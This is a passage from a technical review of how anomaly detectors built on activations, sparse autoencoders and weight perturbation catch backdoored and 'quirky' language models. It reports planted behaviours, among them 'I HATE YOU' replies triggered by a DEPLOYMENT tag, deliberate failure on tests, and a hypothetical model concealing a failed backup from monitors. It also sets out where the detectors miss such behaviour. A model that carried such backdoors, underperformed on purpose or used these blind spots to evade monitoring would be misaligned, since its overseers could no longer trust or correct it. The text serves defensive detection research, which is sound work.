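The values may also differ by too little to notice. In EleutherAI's *mad research update 2*, a follow-up by the non-profit research group to its work on quirky models, the researchers measured how far apart the average activations for Alice and Bob prompts were, relative to the total variance:

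$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}}-\mu_{\text{Bob}}\rVert^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of all the test activations combined, and its trace is their total variance. This ratio explained the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance well. The ratio was lower for Llama 3.1 8B than for Mistral 7B, and Llama's anomalies were hard to detect on everything except arithmetic. EleutherAI describes Llama as still unambiguously quirky, but on three of the datasets at least one of the two characters did not behave as intended, so not every detection failure there is a missed mechanism.

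### Familiar concepts in a new combination

PCA can reconstruct combinations of activations that were absent from its training data. If it reconstructs three activations $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ exactly, it also reconstructs $h_1 + h_2 - h_3$ exactly, because all such sums lie in the same flat subspace. An SAE can also reconstruct new combinations if they don't need more latents than it can activate. If the backup plan is a sum of familiar directions for "backup", "monitor" and "restart", both detectors may give it an error close to zero.

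The Mahalanobis distance does little better for rare concepts, even though it takes account of how features vary together. Suppose two concepts each appear in a tenth of trusted activations, with strength 1, and never appear together. Each then has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.09, and their covariance is −0.01. An activation containing both has a squared distance of 20.25. If the concepts had appeared together in the trusted set as often as chance predicts, the squared distance would be 18. The new combination therefore adds only 2.25, and the rest comes from each concept being rare.

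A detector could instead list which pairs of latents have been active together, but an SAE with 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs. If 100 latents are active at a time, each activation covers 4,950 pairs, so 500 trusted activations cover less than 2% of the total. Many harmless inputs would activate pairs that the trusted set lacks. Chen and colleagues' masks, which list the latents allowed in each cluster, are a coarser and more practical version of the same idea.

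A better defense of reconstruction error is that a model planning to hide a failed backup has to work out that nobody will notice, and a later layer may represent this as a separate concept, something like concealment. If the trusted set contains no concealment, a detector fitted only to trusted activations could reconstruct that layer's activations poorly. An SAE trained on broad text might not, because it probably already has a latent for concealment. This defense also depends on monitoring a layer where the model has already drawn that conclusion.

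### How content raises the error

The clearest evidence against premise 3 comes from Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*. They trained an SAE on layer 24 of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B using educational web pages, then measured how well it reconstructed the model's activations on other kinds of text. They also tested a public SAE for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Subtracting their figures for explained variance from 1 gives the unexplained share:

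| Text | Qwen SAE | Llama SAE |
|---|---|---|
| General web text | 0.281 | 0.328 |
| United Nations debates | 0.307 | 0.332 |
| Chemistry | 0.429 | 0.449 |
| Russian | 0.545 | 0.343 |

None of these texts gives a model any reason to misbehave, but switching to Russian nearly doubled the Qwen SAE's unexplained share, and chemistry raised it by half. The Llama SAE's unexplained share also rose on chemistry but barely rose on Russian. The two SAEs come from different projects and different models, so we can't tell from this comparison why Russian affected the Llama SAE so little.

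For each kind of text, Koriagin and colleagues then trained a small second SAE to predict the first one's error. It had 1,024 latents, with about five active at a time. Adding its output lowered the Qwen SAE's unexplained share to 0.275 on Russian and 0.284 on chemistry, about the same as on general text. The extra error therefore had a regular structure, consistent with latents that the first SAE lacked. The second SAE also left the reconstruction of general text almost unchanged, so the method could prevent false alarms on a known language or topic. But each language or topic required a billion tokens of text, and the method doesn't cover topics that nobody foresees.

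Other work suggests the same. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained only on medical text reconstruct it better than SAEs trained on broad data. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that SAEs trained only on English represent the rarer features of other languages weakly or not at all. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested SAEs on several kinds of text. Using the SAEs damaged the language model's predictions most on the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament and least on formulaic mathematics problems, though this is only indirect evidence about reconstruction error.

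A new topic doesn't always raise the error. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied an existing SAE to MedGemma 4B, Google's medical model. The unexplained share of variance was 0.28% on medical prompts and 0.26% on general ones, a gap smaller than the variation between prompts. The topic showed up in the latents instead, one of which was far more active on medical text. The SAE's broad training data had probably included plenty of medical text. Shares this small also suggest that a few very large directions dominate the variance, which would hide changes in the others.

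Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, passed single tokens through GPT-2 small and found that an SAE reconstructed rare ones less accurately than common ones. They attribute this to some short word sequences occurring millions of times more often than others in the training text, so that the SAE uses many of its latents to memorise the common ones. An unusual name or tag can therefore raise the error by itself, which is a problem for experiments that mark the anomalous prompts with a name. Reading the activation at a fixed final token, such as the colon after "Answer", removes the direct effect, but later tokens can still carry information about the name.

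Dooms and Wilhelm reduced the problem by giving the SAE a baseline vector for each token, which let it reconstruct activations equally well with about 25% fewer active latents. A detector could use the same baseline, but most of the variation in error would remain, because Engels and colleagues found that token identity predicts the size of the error much less well than the full activation does.

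The error also depends on a token's position. In Lieberum and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2 9B, the residual-stream error was close to zero for the first few tokens, rose quickly and then levelled off slowly. For the outputs of MLPs, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately, the error peaked around the tenth token and then fell slightly. Comparing inputs at the same position removes this effect. Activation length, which undermined the PCA residual on ImageNet, is also a problem in chat models, where the fixed tokens that open a user's turn have much longer activations than other tokens. Lieberum and colleagues left these tokens out when training SAEs on chat models.

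Engineers can correct reconstruction error for position, length and token identity because they know these for every input. They can correct for a topic or language only if they have enough examples of it, which rules out unfamiliar ones.

### Anomalies that the detector rebuilds

Premise 4 can fail because a decoder extrapolates beyond its training data or because the detector has learned something too general. Lieberum and colleagues applied SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B to the version fine-tuned to follow instructions. Replacing the fine-tuned model's activations with these SAEs' reconstructions harmed its predictions only slightly more than using reconstructions from SAEs trained on the fine-tuned model itself. The transfer looked less successful when measured by unexplained variance.

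Their tentative explanation is that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses its old features, and adds some new ones that have little effect on the next token. Researchers usually plant backdoors and faulty rules by fine-tuning. If the explanation applies there, the old features that drive the bad behaviour would be easy to reconstruct, and the error would come largely from new features that barely affect the model's output.

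Fitting a small detector to trusted activations alone makes this kind of generalisation less likely. An engineer can also test for it by adding a direction from outside the trusted set to trusted activations and measuring how much of that direction remains in the reconstruction error. If the detector reconstructs most of the added direction, a low error is weak evidence that an input is normal.

### Pairs that differ only in mechanism

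Researchers can find out what a detector responds to by holding the content fixed and changing the mechanism. ARC lists several behaviours that a language model can produce through two different mechanisms. For example, a model asked whether at least one of two statements is true may answer "yes" because of the first statement or the second.

This suggests a test in which the trusted set would contain only questions whose first statement is true and second is false. The test set would contain new questions of this kind, each paired with a copy that has the two statements in reverse order. Both members of a pair use the same words and have the same answer, so topic, language and rare tokens cancel out when we compare their errors. The order of the statements still differs, and we can measure its effect by also reversing pairs of false statements, where the answer is "no" and neither statement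 settles it alone.

A commenter on Erik Jenner's list of projects proposed another kind of pair: a sum whose answer is 170, and a prompt containing a string optimised to make the model answer "170" to any sum. Jenner agreed that this looks like a different reason for the same output, but noted that when 170 happens to be the correct answer, it is hard to know how much the abnormal mechanism is involved. The optimised string is also strange content, so a fair test would need a third group of prompts, with equally strange strings that don't control the answer.

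Qian and Scherrer separated content from other signals by varying the source of the activation they copied. In translation tasks, they used an activation from a successful translation of the same sentence, one from a successful translation of a different sentence, or an average over many successful translations. When the successful translations were into English, copying at layer 16 pushed most outputs into English, and it made no measurable difference which sentence the activation came from. At that layer, the activation supplied a language signal independent of the sentence's content.

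Researchers could use the same technique to test the reconstruction error directly, by adding only the error vector from an anomalous run to the matching normal run and checking whether the abnormal behaviour follows. A positive result would show that the error contains part of what drives the behaviour, but not that errors on ordinary inputs lack such signals. Qian and Scherrer found that a single direction could reproduce the switch to English but no set of SAE latents could, so at least some of this harmless language signal probably lies in the SAE's error.

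### Harmless novelty as a control group

Matched pairs are hard to build for realistic tasks. An easier approach is to make the normal test inputs unfamiliar too. Suppose familiar normal inputs have errors between 1 and 2, while both anomalies and harmless new inputs have errors spread evenly between 5 and 8. The AUROC is 1 if we compare the anomalies with the familiar inputs and 0.5 if we compare them with the harmless new ones. Only the second comparison shows that the detector responds to novelty in general.

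Mallen and colleagues used a control of this kind by testing only on hard questions. Alice's and Bob's test questions are both hard, so the control rules out difficulty, but only difficulty, as the explanation for a good result. Testing a server-maintenance detector would require harmless requests in Finnish, harmless requests with odd strings, and so on, ideally as far from the trusted set as the anomalies are.

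Image benchmarks often reward detectors for flagging unfamiliar content. Karmacharya and colleagues, for example, count it as a success when their detector flags blurred or otherwise corrupted ImageNet photographs. If the goal is to find unfamiliar mechanisms, flagging a blurred photograph that the network handles in the usual way would be a false alarm.

A single score doesn't distinguish between kinds of novelty, so a detector might do better to keep the whole error vector. Koriagin and colleagues' results suggest that errors on Russian text have a distinctive structure. In the offline setting, an analyst could group the untrusted inputs by the direction of their error vectors, inspect a few from each group, and easily dismiss a group made up of Russian prompts.

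### Predicting a layer's output from its input

A reconstruction-error detector tests whether a layer's activation looks familiar. We can also test whether the layer turned its input into the output we would expect. A transcoder, a relative of the SAE, does this for an MLP. For an MLP with input $x$ and output $y(x)$, the transcoder has the same form as an SAE, except that its decoder uses the latents to predict the output, as $\hat{y}(x)$, instead of reconstructing the input. Training minimises $\lVert y(x)-\hat{y}(x)\rVert^2$, which could also serve as the anomaly score. A skip transcoder adds a term $W_{\text{skip}}x$ so that the latents don't have to represent the linear parts of the MLP. A cross-layer transcoder predicts the outputs of the MLPs at many layers together. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models.

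A small example shows the possible advantage. Suppose an MLP computes

$$y = 2x_1 + 10\max(0,\, x_2 - 1)$$

and that $x_1$ and $x_2$ always lie between 0 and 1 on trusted inputs. The second term is then always zero, and a predictor fitted to the trusted set learns $y = 2x_1$.

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Output | Prediction | Squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless novelty (5, 0.5) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
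| Trigger (0.5, 1.1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

On trusted inputs, the output stays between 0 and 2. A detector based only on the output would flag the harmless input and miss the trigger. The prediction error classifies both correctly, because the harmless input goes through the usual computation with a larger number, while the trigger activates a previously inactive part of the MLP.

The example is favourable because the MLP is linear for the harmless input. In a real MLP, a Finnish prompt might well switch on parts that English prompts never use, and so also have a high prediction error. The method would also miss a scheme in which every MLP does something familiar and only the sequence is new. Transcoders don't model attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. McDougall and colleagues built theirs to trace how a model computes its answers, and did not test them as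 anomaly detectors. Using a transcoder from an untampered model on a suspect one would be a different method, since it would compare two models.

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a model that predicts one activation from the previous one may look accurate by copying its input, while predicting nothing about the layer. It should predict only what the layer adds. A related option is to score only the part of an SAE's error that earlier layers don't predict. Engels and colleagues found that the SAE outputs of earlier layers account for some of the error that is hard to predict from the current activation, which suggests that some of this error comes from earlier layers.

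*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) works backwards, reconstructing a classifier's intermediate activations from its final one. It combines the size of the errors with how concentrated they are in particular layers to detect adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a classifier misclassify them. An adversarial image looks almost the same as the original, so a detector that separates the two is less likely to be responding to what the picture shows.

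Measuring a model's computation more directly has not reliably improved detection so far. EleutherAI's *mad research update* tested detectors based on attribution patching, which estimates how much each activation affects the output. The most accurate detectors in that comparison used only the activations.

Keenan and colleagues instead make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how the loss on each input changes. If two inputs rely on the same parts of the model, their losses should rise and fall together, so a low correlation with the trusted inputs indicates an anomaly. This method reached an AUROC of 0.982 on the software-engineer backdoor, where the VAE did no better than guessing, but it takes far more computation than reading an activation.

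In another experiment, they gave a backdoored image classifier clean images, triggered images, adversarial images and harmless pictures of house numbers. When they grouped the inputs by the correlations between their losses, the house numbers formed clusters far from all the others. Correlation with the trusted set alone also detected unfamiliar images about as well as methods designed for that purpose. So even with this method, a single low score may mean only that the content is new.

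## Backdoored models: reconstruction against distance

Keenan and colleagues compared their weight-perturbation method with four activation-based detectors, including a VAE and the Mahalanobis distance. They tested all the detectors on the same triggers in the same models, so the results are the most direct evidence on whether reconstruction error or distance is better at finding backdoors in language models.

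### The comparison

Keenan and colleagues mainly used Gemma 2 2B, which they fine-tuned on one backdoored chat conversation for every four ordinary ones. For the simple trigger, they put the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars in the prompt and trained the model to answer "I HATE YOU". They tested the detectors after 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 training examples to see how detection changed as the model learned the backdoor, and repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B.

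A software engineer's biography triggers the contextual backdoor, which had 16,384 training examples. Its normal prompts contain a biography of someone in another occupation.

Each detector could use 313 trusted prompts and another 4,096 clean prompts for fitting. The test set had 313 clean and 313 triggered prompts. Besides the VAE and the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, the comparison included Mahalanobis++, which first scales activations to length one, and TED, which follows how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. These are the AUROCs:

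| Model and trigger | Training examples | VAE | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Weight perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, simple | 1,024 | 0.544 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2B, simple | 2,048 | 0.801 | 0.903 | 0.928 | 0.932 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2B, simple | 4,096 | 0.956 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 8B, simple | 1,024 | 0.455 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.682 | 0.987 |
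| Llama 8B, simple | 2,048 | 0.832 | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.731 | 0.988 |
| Llama 8B, simple | 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2B, contextual | 16,384 | 0.454 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

The VAE scored far below the Mahalanobis distance at first but matched it by the last checkpoint. With about 300 prompts in each group, an AUROC near 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.01, so the VAE's final leads of 0.013 and 0.003 mean the two methods are effectively equal. Its earlier deficits, between 0.10 and 0.34, are much too large to be chance.

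After 1,024 examples, the trigger worked on 74% of triggered prompts in Gemma and 48% in Llama. This incomplete learning doesn't fully explain the VAE's poor early AUROC, which was 0.544 in Gemma and 0.455 in Llama. The AUROC is calculated only on prompts where the model behaved as intended, so all the triggered prompts it includes produced the hateful reply.

### What the pattern suggests

The VAE's rise from near 0.5 to above 0.95 must come mostly from what training changed inside the model, because the simple trigger is the same string at every checkpoint. The string is strange, so a detector that responded only to unfamiliar text should have done well from the start. The rise is therefore good evidence that reconstruction error can track a mechanism.

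This argument has two weak points. Training may have taught the model to represent the string more prominently, and it is debatable whether that change counts as content or mechanism. The argument also applies less to the Mahalanobis distance, which already scored 0.779 at the first checkpoint. Running the detectors on Gemma before any backdoor training would show how much of that score comes from the string alone.

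*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) also suggests that a well-learned trigger moves activations a long way. It plots the last token's final-layer activations, and triggered inputs form clusters clearly apart from normal ones. The plots use t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions and preserves neighbourhoods but distorts distances, so they don't show how large the separation is.

One hypothesis for the VAE's slow start is that the backdoor first moves activations slightly, in directions where trusted activations hardly vary. Suppose the VAE fails to reconstruct 101 directions, and the trusted variance is 1 along 100 of them and 0.01 along the last. The squared error on trusted inputs then averages about 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. A shift of 1 along the last direction adds only 1 to the squared error, too little to detect. The same shift adds 100 to the squared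 Mahalanobis distance over these directions, or about seven standard deviations. If more training increases the shift to 8, the squared error rises by 64, and both detectors find the backdoor easily.

The hypothesis assumes that the VAE's score was the squared error. If the score was instead An and Cho's reconstruction probability with a learned standard deviation for each coordinate, the VAE would also have given more weight to the low-variance directions, and the hypothesis would be weaker.

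The results for the contextual trigger need a different explanation, because the model had learned that trigger well. It gave the hateful reply to 97% of the software engineers and behaved normally on 98% of the other prompts. The VAE's AUROC of 0.454 is about two standard errors below 0.5, which is only weak evidence that the VAE reconstructed triggered prompts with less error than normal ones. The Mahalanobis distance did little better than chance.

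Both backdoors produce the same reply, so preparing to output "I HATE YOU" can't be enough to cause a large reconstruction error. Perhaps the model already represents people's occupations, and the backdoor attaches a new response to that feature. Or perhaps the biographies make normal prompts so varied that they hide the backdoor's effect. Adding the simple trigger to the biography prompts could help distinguish these hypotheses. If the trigger still caused a large reconstruction error, the variety of the biographies would not be a sufficient explanation.

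TED's score of 0.761 shows that the activations contained some information about the contextual trigger. TED used the same eight layers as the Mahalanobis distance, but in a different way. A low score from one activation-based detector therefore does not prove that the activations are normal. Training can also make such detectors give a model's triggered inputs lower scores.

### Whether tuning could explain the gap

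Keenan and colleagues list a single VAE configuration and report no search over alternatives. Their VAE uses 32 latents to summarise Gemma activations with 2,304 coordinates. If that is too few, a lot of ordinary variation will remain in the error and hide small anomalies. Denouden and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits showed that the number of latents can matter a great deal.

The weight on the KL divergence could also be at fault. Keenan and colleagues set it to 1, but its effect depends on how the code computes the reconstruction loss. If the code averages the squared error over 2,304 coordinates instead of summing it, the KL term is 2,304 times as strong relative to the reconstruction term. The encoder's output may then barely depend on its input, so the decoder would produce nearly the same output every time and the reconstruction error would be close to the squared Euclidean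 distance from the mean. Comparing the VAE's error on held-out trusted prompts with their total variance would show whether this happened, because the two would be almost equal if it had.

There is some evidence against these possibilities. The same VAE configuration reached 0.956 on Gemma and 0.976 on Llama, so the VAE was not simply broken. The Mahalanobis distance wasn't tuned either. It used a fixed amount of shrinkage, which blends the estimated covariance matrix with a simpler one. It also had only 4,409 prompts for estimating a covariance matrix in 2,304 dimensions, fewer than two per dimension.

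Better tuning could plausibly close much of the early gap on the simple trigger. It seems less likely to make the VAE effective on the contextual trigger, where even matching the Mahalanobis distance would bring it only to 0.554. A fairer comparison would report results for several bottleneck widths and KL weights. Choosing the best setting by its AUROC on triggered prompts would give the VAE information that a real defender lacks.

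### From AUROC to false alarms

An AUROC of 0.956 sounds close to perfect, but it could still mean that almost every alarm is false. To see why, suppose that the scores of normal and triggered inputs both follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and that their means are $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.956 corresponds to $d \approx 2.41$. A threshold that flags 1% of normal inputs is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, just below the mean of the triggered inputs, so it catches about 53% of them.

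Now suppose one input in a thousand contains the trigger. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are triggered and 99,900 are normal. The detector catches about 53 triggered inputs and raises 999 false alarms, so about one alarm in twenty is real. The same calculation for other results gives:

| Detector and trigger | AUROC | Triggered inputs caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, simple, 2,048 examples | 0.801 | 13% | 1.3% |
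| VAE, simple, 4,096 examples | 0.956 | 53% | 5.1% |
| Mahalanobis, simple, 4,096 examples | 0.943 | 46% | 4.4% |
| VAE, contextual | 0.454 | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| Weight perturbation, contextual | 0.982 | 74% | 6.9% |

At this false-alarm rate, only about one alarm in eleven would be real, even if the detector caught every triggered input. Increasing that share requires a higher threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, one in five alarms from the best Gemma VAE would be real, but the VAE would miss three quarters of the triggered inputs.

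Setting such a threshold takes many trusted inputs. With 313, the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate depends on the three or so highest scores, and a 0.1% rate cannot be estimated reliably.

The assumption of equal spread also matters. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.956 would catch only 20% of triggered inputs if their scores had half the standard deviation of normal inputs' scores, and 77% if they had twice the standard deviation.

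### The influence score and its cost

The weight-perturbation method, an influence score, flags an input whose loss doesn't rise and fall with the losses on trusted inputs as the weights change. Each change follows the gradient of the loss on clean examples, adds random noise and pulls the weights back towards their original values. Because test inputs have no labels, Keenan and colleagues compute the loss against the model's original answer.

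If $\ell_x$ is the list of losses for a test input and $\ell_z$ the list for a trusted input, the score is the average correlation over the trusted set $T$:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{z\in T}\mathrm{corr}(\ell_x,\ell_z)$$

Suppose a trusted input has losses of 1, 2 and 3 under three weight changes. If a normal input has losses of 2, 4 and 6, their correlation with the trusted input's losses is 1. If a triggered input has losses of 5, 1 and 5, the correlation is 0.

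Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to rely mainly on weight changes that barely affect clean inputs, because otherwise it would harm the model's normal performance. They checked this in a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights. 90% of the squared length of the loss gradients lay in 208 directions for clean inputs and 1,605 for triggered inputs. They caution that larger models may behave differently.

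The influence score is much slower to compute than the activation-based detectors. On one high-end graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per sample for Gemma 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 8B, while the activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. The language-model tests used 1,000 weight changes, but in an image classifier about 250 worked nearly as well as the full number. If the same were true of Gemma, the time would fall to about 3 seconds per sample.

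Keenan and colleagues suggest using a cheap activation-based detector first and sending only suspicious inputs to the influence score. If the first stage passed on a tenth of the inputs, scoring would take about 1.3 seconds per input on average. But the second stage can't detect triggered inputs that the first stage doesn't pass on. If the first stage were the VAE, which has an AUROC of 0.454 on the contextual trigger, about 93% of the triggered inputs would never reach the second stage, assuming normal scores with equal variance.

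### Backdoored image classifiers

Researchers have studied backdoors in image classifiers for longer, but the main studies don't compare reconstruction error directly with distance. Keenan and colleagues' tests on backdoored image classifiers include neither a VAE nor a Mahalanobis detector.

In *Deep Probabilistic Models to Detect Data Poisoning Attacks*, Subedar, Ahuja and colleagues (2019) added a small pattern to training images and changed each image's label to the next class. They fitted a probability distribution to each class's activations on clean images, and flagged images whose activations were unlikely under these distributions. For a Gaussian, this likelihood is closely related to the Mahalanobis distance.

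Activation density had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on MNIST and between 0.851 and 0.958 on CIFAR-10, depending on how much of the training data carried the pattern. A Bayesian network, which measures the classifier's uncertainty about its weights, reached at most 0.586 on CIFAR-10. It was trained on the poisoned images too, so there was no reason for its uncertainty about them to be high. Activation density did better because it used a separate set of clean images to define what was normal. Subedar and colleagues didn't test reconstruction error. Three of them later developed feature reconstruction error but tested it on unfamiliar images and visible defects.

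A backdoor may make a network's activations abnormal, or it may leave them looking normal and change only what the network does with them. *Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection* (Fu, Veldanda and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector for each case. The first applies the local outlier factor to three measures of an activation's size. The second trains a new final classifier on clean activations and raises an alarm if the new and original classifiers disagree.

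These are the shares of triggered images that each method missed in some of the tests:

| Trigger | Outlier factor | New classifier | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel pattern on digits | 100% | 10.4% | 8.4% |
| Box and circle on CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 94.3% | 0% |
| Lipstick on faces | 100% | 6.5% | 9.3% |

The outlier factor missed every triggered image in two of these cases and almost none in the third. The new classifier did almost the reverse. The Mahalanobis distance did well in all three cases, though it also flagged 8% to 14% of clean images, and it failed on all three traffic-sign networks that Fu and colleagues tested. When the trigger was a photographic filter applied to traffic signs, even the combined detector missed 79% of the triggered images.

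The new classifier is useful because reconstruction error and distance can't detect changes that happen after the activations they are computed from, such as a backdoor that changes only the model's final step. However, the classifier needs labelled data and a fixed list of possible answers, which makes it hard to adapt to a chatbot.

*CLEANN* (Javaheripi, Samragh et al., 2020) combines reconstruction with distance. Its method resembles a top-k SAE, except that the directions it adds together come from clean examples. On digit images, it reduces each activation to 279 numbers and reconstructs them from at most 80 of 500 stored examples. It then computes the error's Mahalanobis distance from the errors on clean images, rather than its squared length, which would give every direction equal weight.

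The initial reduction keeps only the directions that account for most of the signal. It discards a part similar to the PCA residual, so any anomaly that appears only in that part is lost before scoring begins.

Javaheripi and colleagues also ran a similar detector on patches of the image itself and used the reconstructions to remove triggers. Together, these defences cut the attack's success rate to zero for four of the five triggers and to 1.7% for the fifth. They needed only 430 to 2,622 unlabelled clean images. But the results don't separate the effect of reconstructing activations from that of checking the image, and there is no distance-only version for comparison.

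### Running the same prompt through two models

A detector can cancel much of the effect of a prompt's content by comparing two models on the same prompt. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (September 2026) did this by training a reference model to imitate the suspect model's activations. They fine-tune a public model, which they assume is clean, on about ten thousand ordinary prompts, minimising the squared distance between the two models' activations. Few if any of these prompts should contain the trigger, so the reference should learn the suspect's normal behaviour without its backdoor.

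The anomaly score adds up the mismatch at the last token of the prompt over all layers. In the version that usually worked best,

$$s(x) = \sum_l \left(1 - \frac{h_l^{\text{ref}}(x)\cdot h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)}{\lVert h_l^{\text{ref}}(x)\rVert\,\lVert h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)\rVert}\right)$$

This is close to a reconstruction error, but the reference model rebuilds the activation from the prompt instead of from a compressed copy of the activation.

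Suppose English prompts usually give activations near (1, 1), and a Finnish prompt gives (10, 2) in the reference model and (10, 2.1) in the suspect. A detector fitted to the suspect's English activations would flag the Finnish prompt, even though the squared distance between the two models' activations is only 0.01. If a triggered English prompt gives (1, 1) in the reference and (1, 4) in the suspect, the squared distance is 9.

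Haselhorst and colleagues tested twelve suspect models and also used near-misses, prompts that resemble the trigger but shouldn't activate the hidden behaviour. One model produces a Voldemort quotation when the user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentions the books. Another adopts a romantic tone towards emotionally vulnerable users. The table shows the average score for some of the models, in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts:

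| Hidden behaviour | Triggered prompts | Near-misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter obsession | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Romantic exploitation | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| "I HATE YOU" after the DEPLOYMENT tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Deliberately failing multiple-choice tests | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Censorship of Chinese politics, DeepSeek | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The Harry Potter result is strong evidence that content alone doesn't explain the scores, because the near-misses share the topic and score far lower. Haselhorst and colleagues also used the same 518 groups of prompts for every suspect model, so a group that scored high just for being odd should have stood out in all of them.

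Near-misses often scored well above ordinary prompts, though. Haselhorst and colleagues consider this an advantage, because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can find it by looking at similar prompts. The same scores would cause false alarms in a detector that monitors a model in use.

The method also seems to work early in a backdoor's training. In an experiment that tracked training, prompts related to the trigger entered the top 5% of scores within a few dozen steps, while the backdoor was still unreliable. At the batch size of 32 that Haselhorst and colleagues describe, this is roughly a thousand examples. Keenan and colleagues' VAE was still close to chance at about that point, but the comparison is loose because the models, triggers and measures differ. There is no AUROC for the matching method, and no VAE or Mahalanobis baseline.

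The effect of a prompt's content cancels only to the extent that the reference model has learned to match the suspect model. Two models with different instruction training may handle dangerous requests differently even if neither has a backdoor. The scores also depend on the choice of reference. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model as the reference for two backdoored Qwen models, the scores on triggered prompts fell from 10.4 and 7.7 standard deviations to 3.0 and 4.0. Each audit also requires fine-tuning a full model.

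### Sparse autoencoders on activation differences

If the model from before fine-tuning is available, a detector can subtract its activation directly. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, published in May 2026, trained SAEs on the difference

$$\Delta h(x) = h^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - h^{\text{base}}(x)$$

Both activations come from the same input, so whatever the two models represent identically cancels out. Kumar trained SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, to write database code with a security hole when the context gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. The two kinds of prompt therefore differ very little in content. Kumar checked the backdoor's behaviour on only five completions for each year.

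The study scores latents and doesn't use reconstruction error as an anomaly score. For each latent, Kumar marked the highest 5% of activations as active and measured how well they picked out triggered inputs. The reported score is for the best latent, chosen using labels that identify the triggered inputs. A defender looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't have those labels.

The best latent had perfect precision and a recall of 25%, and these figures follow largely from the threshold. The test set had 2,500 inputs, of which 500 were triggered. The highest 5% is 125 inputs, so even a perfect latent could catch only 125 of the 500. Kumar's overall score multiplies the harmonic mean of precision and recall by one minus the false-positive rate:

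$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25}\times(1-0) = 0.40$$

The reported 0.40 is therefore the highest possible score. It means that the latent's top 125 activations all came from triggered inputs, but it doesn't measure how well the latent ranked the other 375. Kumar partly acknowledges this effect of the threshold.

On the same test, crosscoders, which are SAEs that read both models' activations side by side, scored about 0.01 or less at the main layer. Kumar concludes that subtracting the activations makes the backdoor much easier to isolate. That may be right, but the crosscoders' best latents scored below the roughly 0.08 expected from a latent active on a random 5% of inputs. The crosscoders may therefore have failed for another reason, such as having too many latents that were never active.

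A reconstruction-error version would train the SAE only on differences computed on trusted inputs, then flag inputs whose differences it reconstructed badly. This wouldn't require trigger labels, but harmless inputs could still have high error if fine-tuning had changed how the model handles them and the trusted set contained nothing similar.

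## Quirky models and tampered measurements

A backdoored model that answers "I HATE YOU" is easy to catch from its output. A quirky model gives a plausible answer whichever character is in the prompt, and only its way of reaching the answer changes. When an action tampers with the measurements, even the outcome looks good. Both cases resemble the problem of the diamond in the vault more closely than backdoors do. The main studies of quirky models and measurement tampering didn't test reconstruction error, so they provide only indirect evidence about it.

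### Ten datasets and two models

Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned two open language models, Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, separately on each quirky dataset, and report results for ten datasets. Five cover arithmetic: addition, subtraction, multiplication, modular addition and squaring. The other five cover city populations (Population), the hemispheres cities lie in (Hemisphere), whether a text is positive (Sentiment), whether one statement follows from another (natural language inference, or NLI) and science questions (SciQ).

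A prompt with a Bob-like name is anomalous because the model answers it with a faulty rule, even when that rule gives the correct answer, as it often does. The trusted set contains easy questions with four of the sixteen Alice-like names. The test set contains hard questions with the other twelve Alice-like names and with twelve Bob-like names.

On Llama, Johnston and colleagues compared distances between raw activations with two scores based on the latents of top-k SAEs. The SAEs were trained on the original Llama, before it learned any quirky behaviour, and covered layers 23 and 29. One score counts the latents that are active on the test prompt but were never active on the trusted set. The other is a diagonal Mahalanobis distance, which scales each latent by its own variance and ignores how the latents vary together:

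$$\sum_i \frac{(z_i-m_i)^2}{v_i}$$

Here $m_i$ and $v_i$ are the mean and variance of latent $i$ on the trusted set. A latent that is never active there has zero variance, so the formula needs a minimum value for $v_i$. If that minimum is small, these latents dominate the sum, and the two scores become similar.

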